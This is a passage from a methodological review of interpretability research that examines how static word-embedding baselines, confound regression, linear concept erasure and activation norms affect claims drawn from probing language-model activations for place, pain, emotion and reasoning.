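Barenholtz gave the static baseline the identity of each entity, which a language model has to work out from the name. The place dataset also came from Wikipedia, and the entity vectors were trained using the links between articles. An article about a town probably links to its region and neighbours, so these vectors may contain more direct geographic information than the term "word association" suggests. For these reasons, he treats the entity vectors as an existence proof, not as a fair competitor to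 the language models.

Representations can differ even when their R² is equal. Pythia-2.8B and the entity vectors have nearly the same R² on places, but the median error of the entity vectors is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large misses can offset much better precision on typical places.

Even when a static baseline does well, the probe's result still supports the claim that the activations contain information about location. Nearby places share languages, institutions and climate, so writers use similar words about them. In the causal terms introduced earlier, location influences word associations, which influence the activations, so word associations are a mediator and not a confounder. The baseline's success is a problem for the stronger claim that the model has organized this information into a map, because decoding accuracy would be much the same without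 one.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe and whose activity follows the true location or date across several types of entity. They regard this as strong evidence that the model uses these features. Barenholtz limits his conclusions to the probes and does not test the neurons.

### A direction for pain

Static embeddings can also serve as a baseline for claims about states the model itself might have. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 200 sentences, half of which describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls that share one property with pain: fear, negative emotion, bad events in the world, painless bodily sensations, or neutral statements.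 Every sentence ends with "I feel:". They wrote one version in natural language and another from templates in which only one or two key words change.

They computed a difference-of-means direction between the pain sentences and the pooled controls. They then removed from it the principal components (the directions along which data vary most) that account for half the variance among the controls. The table shows how well projections onto the resulting direction separate held-out pain sentences from held-out controls.

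| AUROC | Natural sentences | Templated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Best keyword baseline | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Averaged static embeddings | 0.85–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 |

The keyword result comes from an independent review, which concluded that the separation was not lexical, but the static embeddings make that conclusion doubtful. A keyword count treats "ache" and "sore" as unrelated, whereas their static vectors are similar, and this kind of similarity closes about half the gap between the keywords and the language models. The language models still score higher, although their scores come from the best of many layers, a choice that static embeddings don't offer.

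Tagliabue and colleagues added sentences that explicitly describe injuries as painless, to check whether the direction simply encoded injury. On a standardized scale where pain sentences score about +0.7 to +0.9, these "numb" sentences scored between −0.4 and +0.3 in the language models. Barenholtz obtained scores of −0.07 to −0.67 from averaged words. A model can therefore pass this check without combining the injury with the statement that it doesn't hurt.

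The models' directions clearly do better than the static directions on a different control set, which contains intense positive experiences that are as arousing as pain but pleasant. The static direction from the natural sentences separated pain from these with an AUROC of only 0.66–0.71. The static direction from the templated sentences was close to chance on this set and on everyday statements (0.44–0.60). Tagliabue and colleagues report that their directions separated pain from both sets in all 25 models.

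### How the choice of baseline changes a cosine

A direction that separates pain from controls could encode distress in general rather than pain specifically. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this and found that their pain direction had a cosine similarity of only +0.12 with a fear direction and +0.21 with a negative-emotion direction. These values suggest that the pain and fear directions are nearly unrelated, but they depend heavily on how the directions are built.

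A simplified case with two dimensions, distress and hurt, shows why. Give pain sentences the coordinates (1, 1). Fear, negative emotion and bad events are at (1, 0), and neutral sentences and painless sensations at (0, 0). The calculation then goes as follows:

- Measured from the neutral sentences, pain points to (1, 1) and fear to (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.71.
- The mean of the five controls is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it from pain gives (0.4, 1), and the cosine with the same fear direction falls to 0.37.
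- The controls differ from one another only in distress. Removing their main component leaves (0, 1) for pain, and the cosine is 0.

The pain sentences express as much distress as the fear sentences throughout. Only the arithmetic has changed.

Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the pain direction orthogonal to these controls by construction, so they rebuilt all the directions against a common baseline, first using the neutral sentences and then the pooled controls. Barenholtz did the same with static embeddings and got nearly the same cosines.

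| Baseline | Pain and fear, models | Pain and fear, static | Pain and negative emotion, models | Pain and negative emotion, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | +0.12 | −0.01 to +0.05 | +0.21 | +0.14 to +0.23 |
| Neutral sentences | +0.58 | +0.54 to +0.61 | +0.77 | +0.71 to +0.76 |
| Pooled controls | +0.08 | +0.03 to +0.13 | +0.14 | +0.06 to +0.10 |

Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion but also has a part distinct from both. This describes their numbers fairly, but it describes averaged word vectors equally well. One difference is the overlap with sadness, which is +0.38 in the language models and only +0.10 to +0.19 in the static embeddings.

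### What averaged words do not reproduce about pain

The latest version of *The Pain Axis* includes its own static-embedding control. Tagliabue and colleagues also find that averaged word vectors separate the natural pain sentences from the controls (AUROC 0.84–0.88), but they argue that this reproduces only one property of the pain direction. The directions from the natural and the templated sentences largely agree in the language models, with a cosine of +0.61, while the cosine in the static embeddings is between +0.14 and +0.30. This suggests that each set has its own vocabulary and that the models represent something the two sets share.

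Their other main argument concerns who is being harmed. They wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, rejects or manipulates the model, and in others the user describes their own suffering. They measured the activation just before the model replied. On a standardized scale, harm to the model scored +0.43 and the user's suffering −0.60, a gap of 1.03. With the four static embeddings they tried, the gap ranged from −0.44 to +0.30. Changing pain sentences from the first to the third person also lowered the language models' average score from +0.84 to −0.07. Among the static embeddings, only fastText showed a clear drop, from +0.68 to +0.29.

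Averaged words can't explain these results, so the direction must depend on context, but this doesn't show that it represents the model's own pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke the hostile lines and the user was about to reply, the gap was still 0.98. They accept that the direction may track harm to whoever speaks next. They also report that steering with the direction changes what models choose to do, and no static baseline can address that type of evidence.

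Vocabulary may partly explain one of the more surprising findings of Tagliabue and colleagues. Conversations about the user's physical pain had the lowest score of all 21 categories, and they suggest that physical pain is the least central kind of pain for language models. But the same category ranked between 16th and 21st in the static embeddings. They reply that the causes differ, since only the language models consistently lower the score when the pain is someone else's. That may be right, but it shows only that the models have an additional reason for the low score, and vocabulary may still contribute to it.

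### Emotions in stories that never name them

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The prompt forbade the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main components of variation in neutral text and interpreted each resulting direction as encoding the broad concept of an emotion.

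Anthropic did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used a public replication corpus by Ogunlana (2026), in which a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote stories from the same prompt for 12 emotions. Of 1,300 texts, 493 were discarded, almost all because they broke the rule against naming the emotion. This left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. Barenholtz built the directions from three quarters of the topics and tested them on 188 stories about the remaining topics.

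Averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUROC of 0.84–0.88. They assigned 41–51% of the stories to the correct emotion, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. In a second method, which used no stories, Barenholtz took the static vector of the emotion's name, such as "desperate", and subtracted the average vector of the other names. This gave an AUROC of 0.75–0.80. Stories written without a forbidden word can still contain the words that usually accompany it. For example, a story about a desperate man may mention that he has lost his job, that his wife has left him and that the police are coming.

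The stories might be a special case, because their writer was trying to convey an emotion without naming it. Barenholtz therefore repeated the test on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions. Mean AUROC was 0.79–0.82, and fell by only about a point after he removed every comment with an emotion word, a synonym or a related form.

This part of the study is a conceptual replication, and it supports a narrower conclusion than the comparisons for place and pain. Barenholtz had neither the original stories nor Claude's activations, so he could not score the language model on the same texts, and the size of its advantage is unknown. He does show that banning the emotion word does not rule out a lexical explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that dataset confounds probably still affect their directions and that a simple embedding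 model might well arrange the emotions in a similar way.

Sofroniew and colleagues' better evidence comes from texts that differ in very few words. In one template, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, says they feel great and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, activation along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers, most clearly just before the model's reply. It showed no systematic difference in the early layers.

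Averaged word vectors could not produce this pattern for the right reason. If two texts of n words differ in a single word, their averages differ by:

(vector of the new word − vector of the old word) / n

When a baseline averages word vectors, replacing 1,000 with 8,000 moves the average in the same direction whether the text is about milligrams of a drug or steps walked in a day. Likewise, "not" adds the same vector whatever comes after it. In the language model, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar readings at the emotion word in early layers, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version had dropped almost to zero.

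Sofroniew and colleagues also compared two messages, one saying a couple's marriage has been going "really good" and the other "really hard", each followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. Static word vectors don't depend on context, so they are identical for the shared sentence. Activity in the model's late layers still differed along the "happy" direction during that sentence, so the model had carried information forward from the sentence before it.

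These examples show that the directions respond to the meaning of a text in context, which a lexicon cannot do. They are weaker evidence about which meaning each direction tracks. A larger dose of Tylenol makes the situation both more frightening and more dangerous, so activation along a direction that tracked medical danger instead of fear would have risen in the same way.

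## Removing confounds from activations by regression

Researchers who have measured a nuisance variable, such as prompt length, can try to remove it from the activations by residualization. They estimate how each entry of the activation changes with prompt length, subtract that part, and train the probe on what is left. This requires no new prompts or further runs of the model. However, the results are easy to misread, because the subtraction also removes some information about the target whenever the target is correlated with the nuisance variable.

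### The procedure

Let H be a matrix of activations, with one row for each text and one column for each entry of the vector, and let C be a matrix of nuisance variables for the same texts. Length takes up one column of C. A category such as dataset of origin takes up one column per dataset, with a 1 for texts from that dataset and a 0 for all others (a one-hot code). The researchers divide the texts into folds and hold out one fold at a time as test data. For each split, they:

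1. fit a regression on the training texts, H ≈ CB, where B holds one coefficient for each pair of nuisance variable and activation entry;
2. subtract the prediction CB from the training activations;
3. subtract CB from the test activations, using the same B without refitting it;
4. train the probe on the training residuals and score it on the test residuals.

When the confound is a category, the regression predicts each group's average activation, so subtracting the prediction moves every group's average to zero. Researchers can instead apply the subtraction to the probe's scores and the target, then correlate what remains to get a partial correlation.

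The method has a longer history in brain imaging. *Family lexicon*, a study of brain responses to the names of people and places, uses it to remove the effect of name length. The researchers could choose famous names of suitable lengths, but they couldn't choose the names of the participants' friends. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* uses it to remove the effects of eight nuisance variables, including brightness and contrast, from magnetic recordings of brain activity. It fits a separate regression for each sensor at each moment in the first 900 milliseconds after a stimulus appears.

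### What the regression takes from the target

Consider a single activation entry h = aT + bN. The target T and the nuisance N are each +1 for half of the texts and −1 for the other half, and their correlation is r. A regression of h on N finds a slope of ar + b, because N predicts part of the target as well as its own contribution. The residual is:

h − (ar + b)N = a(T − rN)

The nuisance's own contribution, bN, is gone whatever its size. But the target's contribution has shrunk too. Its variance was a², and the variance of the residual is:

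a²(1 − 2r² + r²) = a²(1 − r²)

At r = 0.8, only 36% of the target's variance is left. At r = 1, nothing is left.

A correlation of 0.8 means that the target T and the nuisance N agree on 90% of the texts. The residual is ±0.2a on those texts and ±1.8a on the rest. The 10% of texts where T and N disagree therefore supply 90% of the remaining variance, and a probe trained on the residuals depends heavily on them. If there are few of these texts, or if they are unusual in some other way, the result will be unreliable.

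Accuracy can also fall when the nuisance has no effect on the activations. Suppose b = 0 and random noise with a standard deviation of a/2 is added to the entry. Before the regression, a probe that checks whether h is above zero is right on 98% of texts. After the regression with r = 0.8, it is right on only 69%, even though it was detecting only the target before. A drop in accuracy after residualization therefore does not by itself show that the probe relied on the nuisance.

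Regressing out several nuisance variables leaves a share 1 − R² of the target's variance, where R² is the share that all columns of C together can predict. Adding a column never lowers R², so controlling for a long list of variables may remove most of the target's variance even if no single variable correlates strongly with the target.

One way to avoid the loss is to estimate the nuisance's effect only on texts with the same target value. Among texts with T = −1, the entry is h = −a + bN, so the slope is b. Subtracting bN from every text's entry then leaves aT intact. *JULEARN* (Hamdan, More and colleagues, 2023), a software library for machine learning in neuroscience, provides this option. Its example uses scans from 498 people, some of whom have Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment. Age affects the brain and correlates with disease, so a regression on everyone would attribute part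 of the disease's effect to age. Fitting the regression only on healthy participants avoids this.

For language models, researchers could estimate the effect of length using only non-deductive questions, then subtract it from the activations for all questions. This assumes that length has the same effect in deductive questions, and it requires the non-deductive questions to vary in length. It cannot help when r = 1, because N is then the same for every text with T = −1.

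### Reaction times and leakage between folds

In multivoxel pattern analysis, the brain-imaging counterpart of probing, researchers train a classifier to tell which task a person is doing from their pattern of brain activity. In 2013, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen showed how this could mislead, using a dataset with two tasks that were equally difficult on average. According to Discover's *fmri more voxels more problems*, they found several brain areas whose activity patterns were related to the task, but the relationship disappeared when they controlled for each person's reaction times, which indicate how difficult that person found each task.

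*Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* (Woolgar, Golland and Bode, 2014) explains that a confound can survive averaging across participants when the summary statistic, such as classifier accuracy, ignores the direction of the effect. Suppose one participant is 50 milliseconds slower on the first task and another is 50 milliseconds slower on the second. A traditional analysis averages the signed differences in brain activity, so the effects of reaction time roughly cancel. A classifier trained separately on each participant can exploit the difference in either direction, so both accuracies, and therefore their average, are above 50%. The same can happen with language models when researchers train one probe per task and average the scores. If longer prompts went with positive labels in one task and negative labels in another, length would help both probes even if it were uncorrelated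 with the label overall.

Todd and colleagues objected only to the claim that a brain region represents some information, not to the claim that its activity can predict behaviour. Their result may also be atypical. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* cites two studies that found no such effect of reaction time on task decoding. It reports the same check, repeating the decoding with reaction time as an extra regressor to see whether accuracy falls. As a negative control, it also reports decoding the task from the primary auditory cortex, which has no role in the task and should give chance accuracy.

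Regression can also bias decoding accuracy if researchers fit it on all the data before dividing the data into cross-validation folds. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this when they predicted people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Accuracy was too low, and in some realistic cases it fell significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression separately within each fold.

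A classifier with no information should be right about half the time, but regressing out a confound can push accuracy below that, as a small example shows. Two texts in class A have activations 5 and 3, and two in class B have activations 1 and −3. The nuisance variable is identical to the class, so the regression subtracts each class's average (4 for A and −1 for B). The probe is then trained with one text left out at a time, and it assigns that text to the class with the nearer training average.

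| Text left out | Activation | Residual | Training average, A | Training average, B | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | B |
| A | 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | B |
| B | 1 | +2 | 0 | −2 | A |
| B | −3 | −2 | 0 | +2 | A |

The probe misclassifies every held-out text because the residuals of each class add up to exactly zero. If the held-out text's residual is above zero, the residuals of the rest of its class must average below zero. This happens with any number of texts per class and any number of activation entries. If the regression uses only the training texts, the training residuals of both classes average zero and the probe performs at chance, which is the correct result.

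Hamdan and colleagues describe the more familiar form of data leakage, in which information from the test data enters a preparatory step such as standardization and makes a model look better than it is. Confound regression can instead make a model look worse than it is, and a researcher who expects the confound to explain everything may take the low score as confirmation.

### Reasoning type and dataset of origin

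Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their probe detected task format, mainly because of a test using residualization. They described each question with five numbers: three for its dataset of origin, one for the number of answer options and one for the length of the model's response. They used ridge regression to predict the layer-32 activations from these numbers, subtracted the predictions and retrained the probe on the residuals. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

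This conclusion doesn't follow, because each dataset contains only one type of reasoning and each type appears in only one dataset. One possible model has no separate representation of deduction, and its activations differ between the datasets only because of vocabulary and layout. Another has a dedicated mechanism that adds the same large vector to the activation whenever a question calls for deduction. All the deductive questions come from LogiQA, so the regression attributes this vector to LogiQA and subtracts it. The linear probe's accuracy falls to chance in both models.

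In the notation above, r = 1 and none of the target's variance remains, so Sahoo and colleagues would have found a fall to chance whatever the probe had detected. (A ridge penalty leaves a small part of the group differences, which could keep accuracy slightly above chance.) The result shows that format and reasoning type cannot be separated in these 750 questions, which was already clear from how they chose the questions. Sahoo and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the regression within the folds, but an accuracy this close to one third shows no sign of the bias that Snoek and colleagues found.

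Sahoo and colleagues suggest, but did not run, a milder version that would remove only the number of options and response length, which is itself a later effect, and not dataset of origin. Its result would probably also be hard to interpret. Subtracting the effect of option count moves the average of the two-option questions (αNLI) and the combined average of the four-option questions (LogiQA and ARC) to the same point. LogiQA and ARC then lie on opposite sides of that point, with αNLI between them. A three-way linear probe can still separate three groups in a row, so accuracy might remain close to 100%. That would only confirm what they had already found by dropping the two-option questions.

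One of the paper's reported accuracies also appears to be wrong. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of answer options identifies the reasoning type 33.3% of the time, which is chance, yet they take this as confirmation that option count is easy to exploit. A classifier that answers "abductive" for every two-option question and "deductive" for every four-option question gets all 250 αNLI questions and another 250 right, or 500 out of 750 (66.7%). The corrected figure would support their point much better, since option count alone would identify the label for two thirds of the questions.

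The paper contains a better argument that does not use regression. Sahoo and colleagues assigned labels by dataset, but they concede that ARC questions may involve a mixture of reasoning types. A probe that detected the actual type of reasoning should therefore disagree with the label on some ARC questions. The probe never did, which suggests that it was detecting the dataset. The strength of this evidence depends on how many ARC questions are mislabelled, which the paper does not estimate. If people classified each question individually, without regard to its dataset, the correlation between label and dataset would drop below 1, and a regression on dataset of origin would become informative.

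Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written solutions with short descriptions of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They represented both by the model's last-layer activations and assigned each solution to the description with the highest cosine similarity. The assigned type matched the intended type for 42.5% of solutions, and they infer that the model uses largely the same strategy throughout. But with 750 solutions, this is about five standard errors above chance, so the solutions differ somewhat between datasets. It is also unclear how often the method would correctly classify a plainly deductive solution. If it often failed, a low match would be weak evidence about the model's strategy. A separate steering experiment doesn't depend on the regression or on these descriptions.

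For future work, Sahoo and colleagues propose probing for subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA, where all questions have the same format. The dataset and number of options would then be constant, so the regression could be limited to variables, such as prompt length, that correlate only partly with the subtype.

### Removing countries and word associations

Barenholtz applied the same kind of regression to the activations for place names, removing everything that a one-hot code of each place's country could predict. For Llama-2-7B, this lowered the probe's R² on latitude and longitude from 0.88 to 0.01 or less, about as large a drop as Sahoo and colleagues found.

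Most of that drop was also inevitable. Countries account for about 96% of the variance in latitude, so a probe on the residuals could reach an R² of about 0.04 at most. The important difference is that latitude also varies within countries, so the target keeps some variance after the regression, and a new probe can show whether the activations still predict it. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55. Squaring this gives about 0.30, and 30% of the remaining 4% is an R² of 0.012. The near-zero R² and the fairly high correlation are the same result on two scales, but only the correlation shows that information about location survived.

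Barenholtz then asked how much of the activations' information about location was already available from word associations. He fitted a linear map from averaged static word vectors to the activations and subtracted the map's predictions from the activations. This removed a third or less of the variance in the activations but most of the probe's performance. R² on coordinates fell from 0.88 to 0.27–0.39 for Llama-2-7B, depending on the coordinate and the static vectors, and from 0.76–0.79 to 0.20–0.29 for Pythia-2.8B. R² on year of death fell from 0.78 to 0.29–0.33 for Llama-2-7B.

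Removing this much variance might damage any probe, whatever the removed part contained. To test this, Barenholtz removed random directions that together accounted for the same share of the variance (a variance-matched null). Fitting and subtracting a map with 300 inputs might also do damage in itself, so he repeated the procedure with each static vector assigned to the wrong name (a shuffled null). Lyon, for example, might get the vector for Nairobi. Both controls left the probe's performance almost intact, so the loss depends on removing each place's own word associations.

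Some of the loss was inevitable, and these controls don't measure how much. Static vectors alone predict about half the variance in coordinates and years of death. After everything they predict is removed from the activations, a linear probe can recover only the other half, so its R² can't exceed about 0.5. Removing random directions or mismatched vectors imposes no such limit because they predict almost nothing about location. Llama-2-7B's residual activations still accounted for at least half of the variance that was left to predict.

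Barenholtz combined the two removals to test whether the shared information went beyond country or century. He first subtracted group membership from both the activations and the static vectors. He then removed from the activations whatever could be predicted from what remained of the static vectors, and compared this with removing random directions of equal variance. The table shows how well a new probe ordered places within countries (latitude / longitude) and people within centuries.

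| Removed from the activations | Llama-2-7B, within countries | Pythia-2.8B, within countries | Llama-2-7B, within centuries | Pythia-2.8B, within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Group | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Group and random directions | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Group and static vectors | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

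The static vectors account for part of the ordering within countries, and the difference from the random removal is statistically reliable for every target in both models. But most of the ordering remains, so Llama-2-7B's activations contain information about location beyond the country and averaged word associations. The weak ordering of people within centuries almost disappears. When Barenholtz added the static vectors to the original activations instead of removing them, R² rose by at most 0.01, so the activations already contained nearly all the useful information in the static vectors.

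The geographic information left after the regression is not necessarily a map. Better static word vectors might predict more of the ordering within countries, and the regression removes only what the vectors predict linearly. Removing word associations also removes a mediator, since they are part of how a model could have learned geography.

### Problem syntax in a planning test

A random split into folds lets a probe rely on features of groups it saw in training, and regression removes only the variables that researchers list. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined regression with a harder split. They used ACPBench-Hard, a collection of planning problems in small formal worlds, such as one where trucks and planes deliver packages. It has eight tasks with 130 problems each. One task is to list all the actions that are currently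 possible, and another is to name an action that can never become possible.

Huang and colleagues fitted a statistical model from educational testing to the right and wrong answers of many language models. This statistical model gave each problem two difficulty scores, one for checking individual actions and their effects and one for exploring what can be reached over many steps. They then trained ridge regression probes to predict both scores from the activations of Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They trained each probe on seven tasks and tested it on the eighth. In one version, they first removed from the activations everything predictable from four properties of the formal problem: the number of actions, the number of predicates (the kinds of fact that can be true in that world), an estimate of how many choices are available at each step, and the plan length. The table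 shows the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Probe input | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Activations with problem syntax removed | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Problem syntax only | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Task identity only | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Activations, with shuffled difficulty scores | 3.99 | 4.24 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the activations predict difficulty better than task identity or problem syntax, and that this signal gets stronger with model size. The residualized results support only the first conclusion. In the 9B model, removing syntax hardly changes the error, and the activations keep 89% of their advantage over task identity. In the 27B model, they keep only 31%, and the error is higher than in the 9B model. Most of the larger model's advantage over task identity was therefore linearly related to the four properties.

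Task identity is also a weak baseline with this split. The held-out task's column in the one-hot code is zero for every training problem, so the probe can only predict roughly the average. A probe on activations can do better if the activations encode which tasks resemble each other. For example, the prompts for three of the tasks ask for one item "or None", while others ask for a list or an index. Such wording could indicate difficulty even if the model has not assessed the problem, and the regression on syntax does not remove it.

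Huang and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest error on the held-out tasks, which favours the activations over the two baselines that have no layers to choose from. Hamdan and colleagues warn against tuning and testing on the same data in this way, and recommend choosing settings using only the training data. With eight tasks, that would mean holding out a second task from the remaining seven to choose the layer.

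It is also debatable whether problem syntax is a nuisance variable here. A problem may be harder because it has more choices at each step. If so, the regression removes some of the information about difficulty itself, and the residualized probes underestimate how much of that information the activations contain.

### Erasing a variable from the activations

Residualization requires the value of the nuisance variable for every test text. Linear erasure methods need these values only to fit a fixed transformation, which researchers can then apply to any new activation. The transformation is meant to prevent linear probes from predicting the nuisance variable.

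The simplest approach is to choose directions by hand and remove them. Barenholtz took the static vectors of 68 country names, found the 20 directions along which they vary most and projected these out of every place's vector. R² for predicting latitude fell by 0.095, from 0.47. When he used random sets of words of similar number, frequency and vector length instead, it fell by 0.032 on average. The country names therefore matter, but most of the geographic information lies in other directions, which a hand-made list would probably miss.

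Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds the directions by training. Researchers train a linear classifier to predict the nuisance, take its weight vector w and remove that direction from every activation:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The classifier's weighted sum w·h′ is now zero for every text, so it can no longer distinguish the two groups. A new classifier trained on the changed activations often still succeeds, because removing w's direction can leave part of the difference between the groups' averages. The researchers therefore remove the new classifier's direction as well, and repeat the process until accuracy falls to chance. Each round deletes one dimension, along with anything else the model encodes in it.

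LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in a single step. It relies on a mathematical equivalence: a linear probe can predict a category better than a constant guess only if the category's groups have different average activations. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. The transformation is:

h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation over all texts. The matrix W rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P projects onto the directions in which the groups' averages differ after this rescaling. A nuisance variable with two values has only one such direction. W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. Among all linear transformations that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

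The guarantee covers every linear probe trained with a standard loss function. It is exact on the data used to compute the transformation but only approximate on new texts, and it may fail if those texts come from a different source. Ordinary residualization without a ridge penalty also makes the groups' averages equal on its training data, so the guarantee holds on that data too.

Correlated targets are a problem for erasure too. In the example with T and N, any linear score uncorrelated with N must be a multiple of T − rN, which is what the regression left. In the data of Sahoo and colleagues, erasing dataset of origin would therefore also erase reasoning type. Erasure can even do worse than regression when the target and the nuisance affect the activations along the same single direction. A method that uses only the activation must then remove that direction entirely, while residualization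 can still recover part of the target because it uses the known value of N for each text.

LEACE and residualization can both leave nonlinear traces of a confound. Suppose one entry of the activation is always 0 for prompts without a passage, and either −1 or +1, equally often, for prompts with one. The average is 0 in both groups, so both methods leave the activations unchanged. A linear probe then performs at chance, but a probe that squares the entry is always right. The same problem can occur with numerical variables. If an entry is high for medium-length prompts and low for short and long ones, a regression on length may have a slope of zero and remove nothing, although adding squared length to C would help.

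Sahoo and colleagues' data probably contain traces of this kind. They estimated the effective number of dimensions in each dataset's activations at 20.6 for the deductive questions, 28.5 for the inductive and 33.6 for the abductive, and they also attribute these differences to format. A regression on dataset of origin leaves the differences in place, because subtracting a dataset's average shifts all its activations equally without changing how they are spread. A nonlinear probe might still use the differences to identify the dataset, and so might the model's own later layers, which are also nonlinear. Researchers who use a multilayer probe after linear erasure should therefore train a second multilayer probe on the nuisance variable to check that it performs at chance.

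## Activation size, output confidence and processing load

The regressions described so far removed properties of the text or the problem. A probe's score can also shift with more general changes in the model's processing, even when the target stays the same. The model's activations may get larger, its output may become less certain, or it may have more left to write.

### Size and direction

A linear score w·h can rise with the size of an activation alone. Suppose w has length 1, so that the score is the activation's norm times its cosine with w:

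- An activation with norm 100 and cosine 0.10 scores 10.
- An activation with norm 150 and cosine 0.08 scores 12.

The second activation scores higher even though it is less aligned with w. If hard problems make activations larger, a probe for deduction could give those problems higher scores even when they require no deduction.

Using the cosine alone removes the effect of size, but the cosine can also fall when a model adds unrelated information to an activation. Suppose the added vector is at a right angle to w and increases the first activation's norm from 100 to 150. The projection onto w is still 10, but the cosine falls from 0.10 to 0.067. A researcher comparing only cosines would conclude that the concept had weakened, when the model had only added other information.

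Norms also differ enormously between tokens. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations, which are hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens in the same text. In Qwen3-4B they occur on the first token. This token's activation is about as large as the others until the seventh layer, where the normalization step and the MLP after it abruptly enlarge it. The residual stream carries the large vector through later layers, where its direction and norm are nearly the same for every input, so it contains very little information about the text.

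A massive activation can make an average depend on text length. Suppose the first token has a norm of 10,000 and every other token has a norm of 50. The average norm is about 150 in a text of 100 tokens and about 100 in a text of 200, although the individual norms are the same. Mean pooling has the same problem because the first token contributes a fixed vector divided by the number of tokens, and a linear probe can use the size of that contribution to estimate length. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

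It is also unclear what a large norm means to the network. Before each attention module and MLP, most current models apply RMSNorm (root-mean-square normalization):

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √(mean of the squared entries of h + ε)

Here g holds one learned weight per entry, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant. Doubling h leaves the result almost unchanged, so the next module receives the activation's direction but not its size. Size still has an indirect effect, because modules add their outputs to the unnormalized activation. An output of norm 10, added at a right angle, turns an activation of norm 100 by 5.7 degrees and one of norm 200 by 2.9 degrees. A larger activation is therefore harder for later layers to redirect, but this does not clearly indicate more computation.

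### Activation norm as a sign of reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose the activation norm as a measure of how intensively a model is reasoning. They had models answer questions with and without a written chain of thought and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. They called the latents more active in the chain-of-thought responses "reasoning features". In the Qwen3 models, both these latents and the norm rise sharply in the last quarter of the layers.

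Their theoretical argument assumes that thinking adds a component to the average activation at nearly a right angle to the rest. By Pythagoras:

‖h with thinking‖² ≈ ‖h without thinking‖² + ‖added component‖²

If the norm without thinking is 100 and the added component has length 30, the norm with thinking is 104.4. A component of length 30 that encoded an informal writing style would have the same effect. The argument can't show that reasoning makes the activations larger, because it rests on the assumption that the whole difference between the two kinds of response is reasoning.

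The activation norm correlates with the activity of the reasoning features at 0.84–0.88 (Spearman rank correlation) in the four models tested. But a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation from its latents, so a larger activation generally needs larger latents. Zhang and colleagues also computed these correlations across all layers, and both quantities increase with depth, which may account for much of the agreement. The three entropy measures they compared did worse, but none of them reflects activation size.

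Some of the results use the norms of individual tokens, while others use norms summed over a whole response, which grow with its length. At one late layer of Qwen3-8B, thinking responses had higher norms than direct answers when compared token by token, so this result isn't due to summing over more tokens. The two kinds of response still contain different words, which could affect the norms.

Zhang and colleagues choose among several candidate answers by adding up the activation norms over all tokens and the upper two thirds of the layers, then selecting the answer with the highest total. At a single layer, a response of 500 tokens with an average norm of 100 totals 50,000. One of 600 tokens with an average norm of 90 totals 54,000 and would be selected despite its smaller activations. Attributing the method's benefit to activation size would require comparing it with simply choosing the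 longest answer, or dividing each total by the number of tokens. Length could also explain their finding that total norms are much higher on difficult benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics competition, than on MMLU-Pro, since models usually write longer solutions to harder problems.

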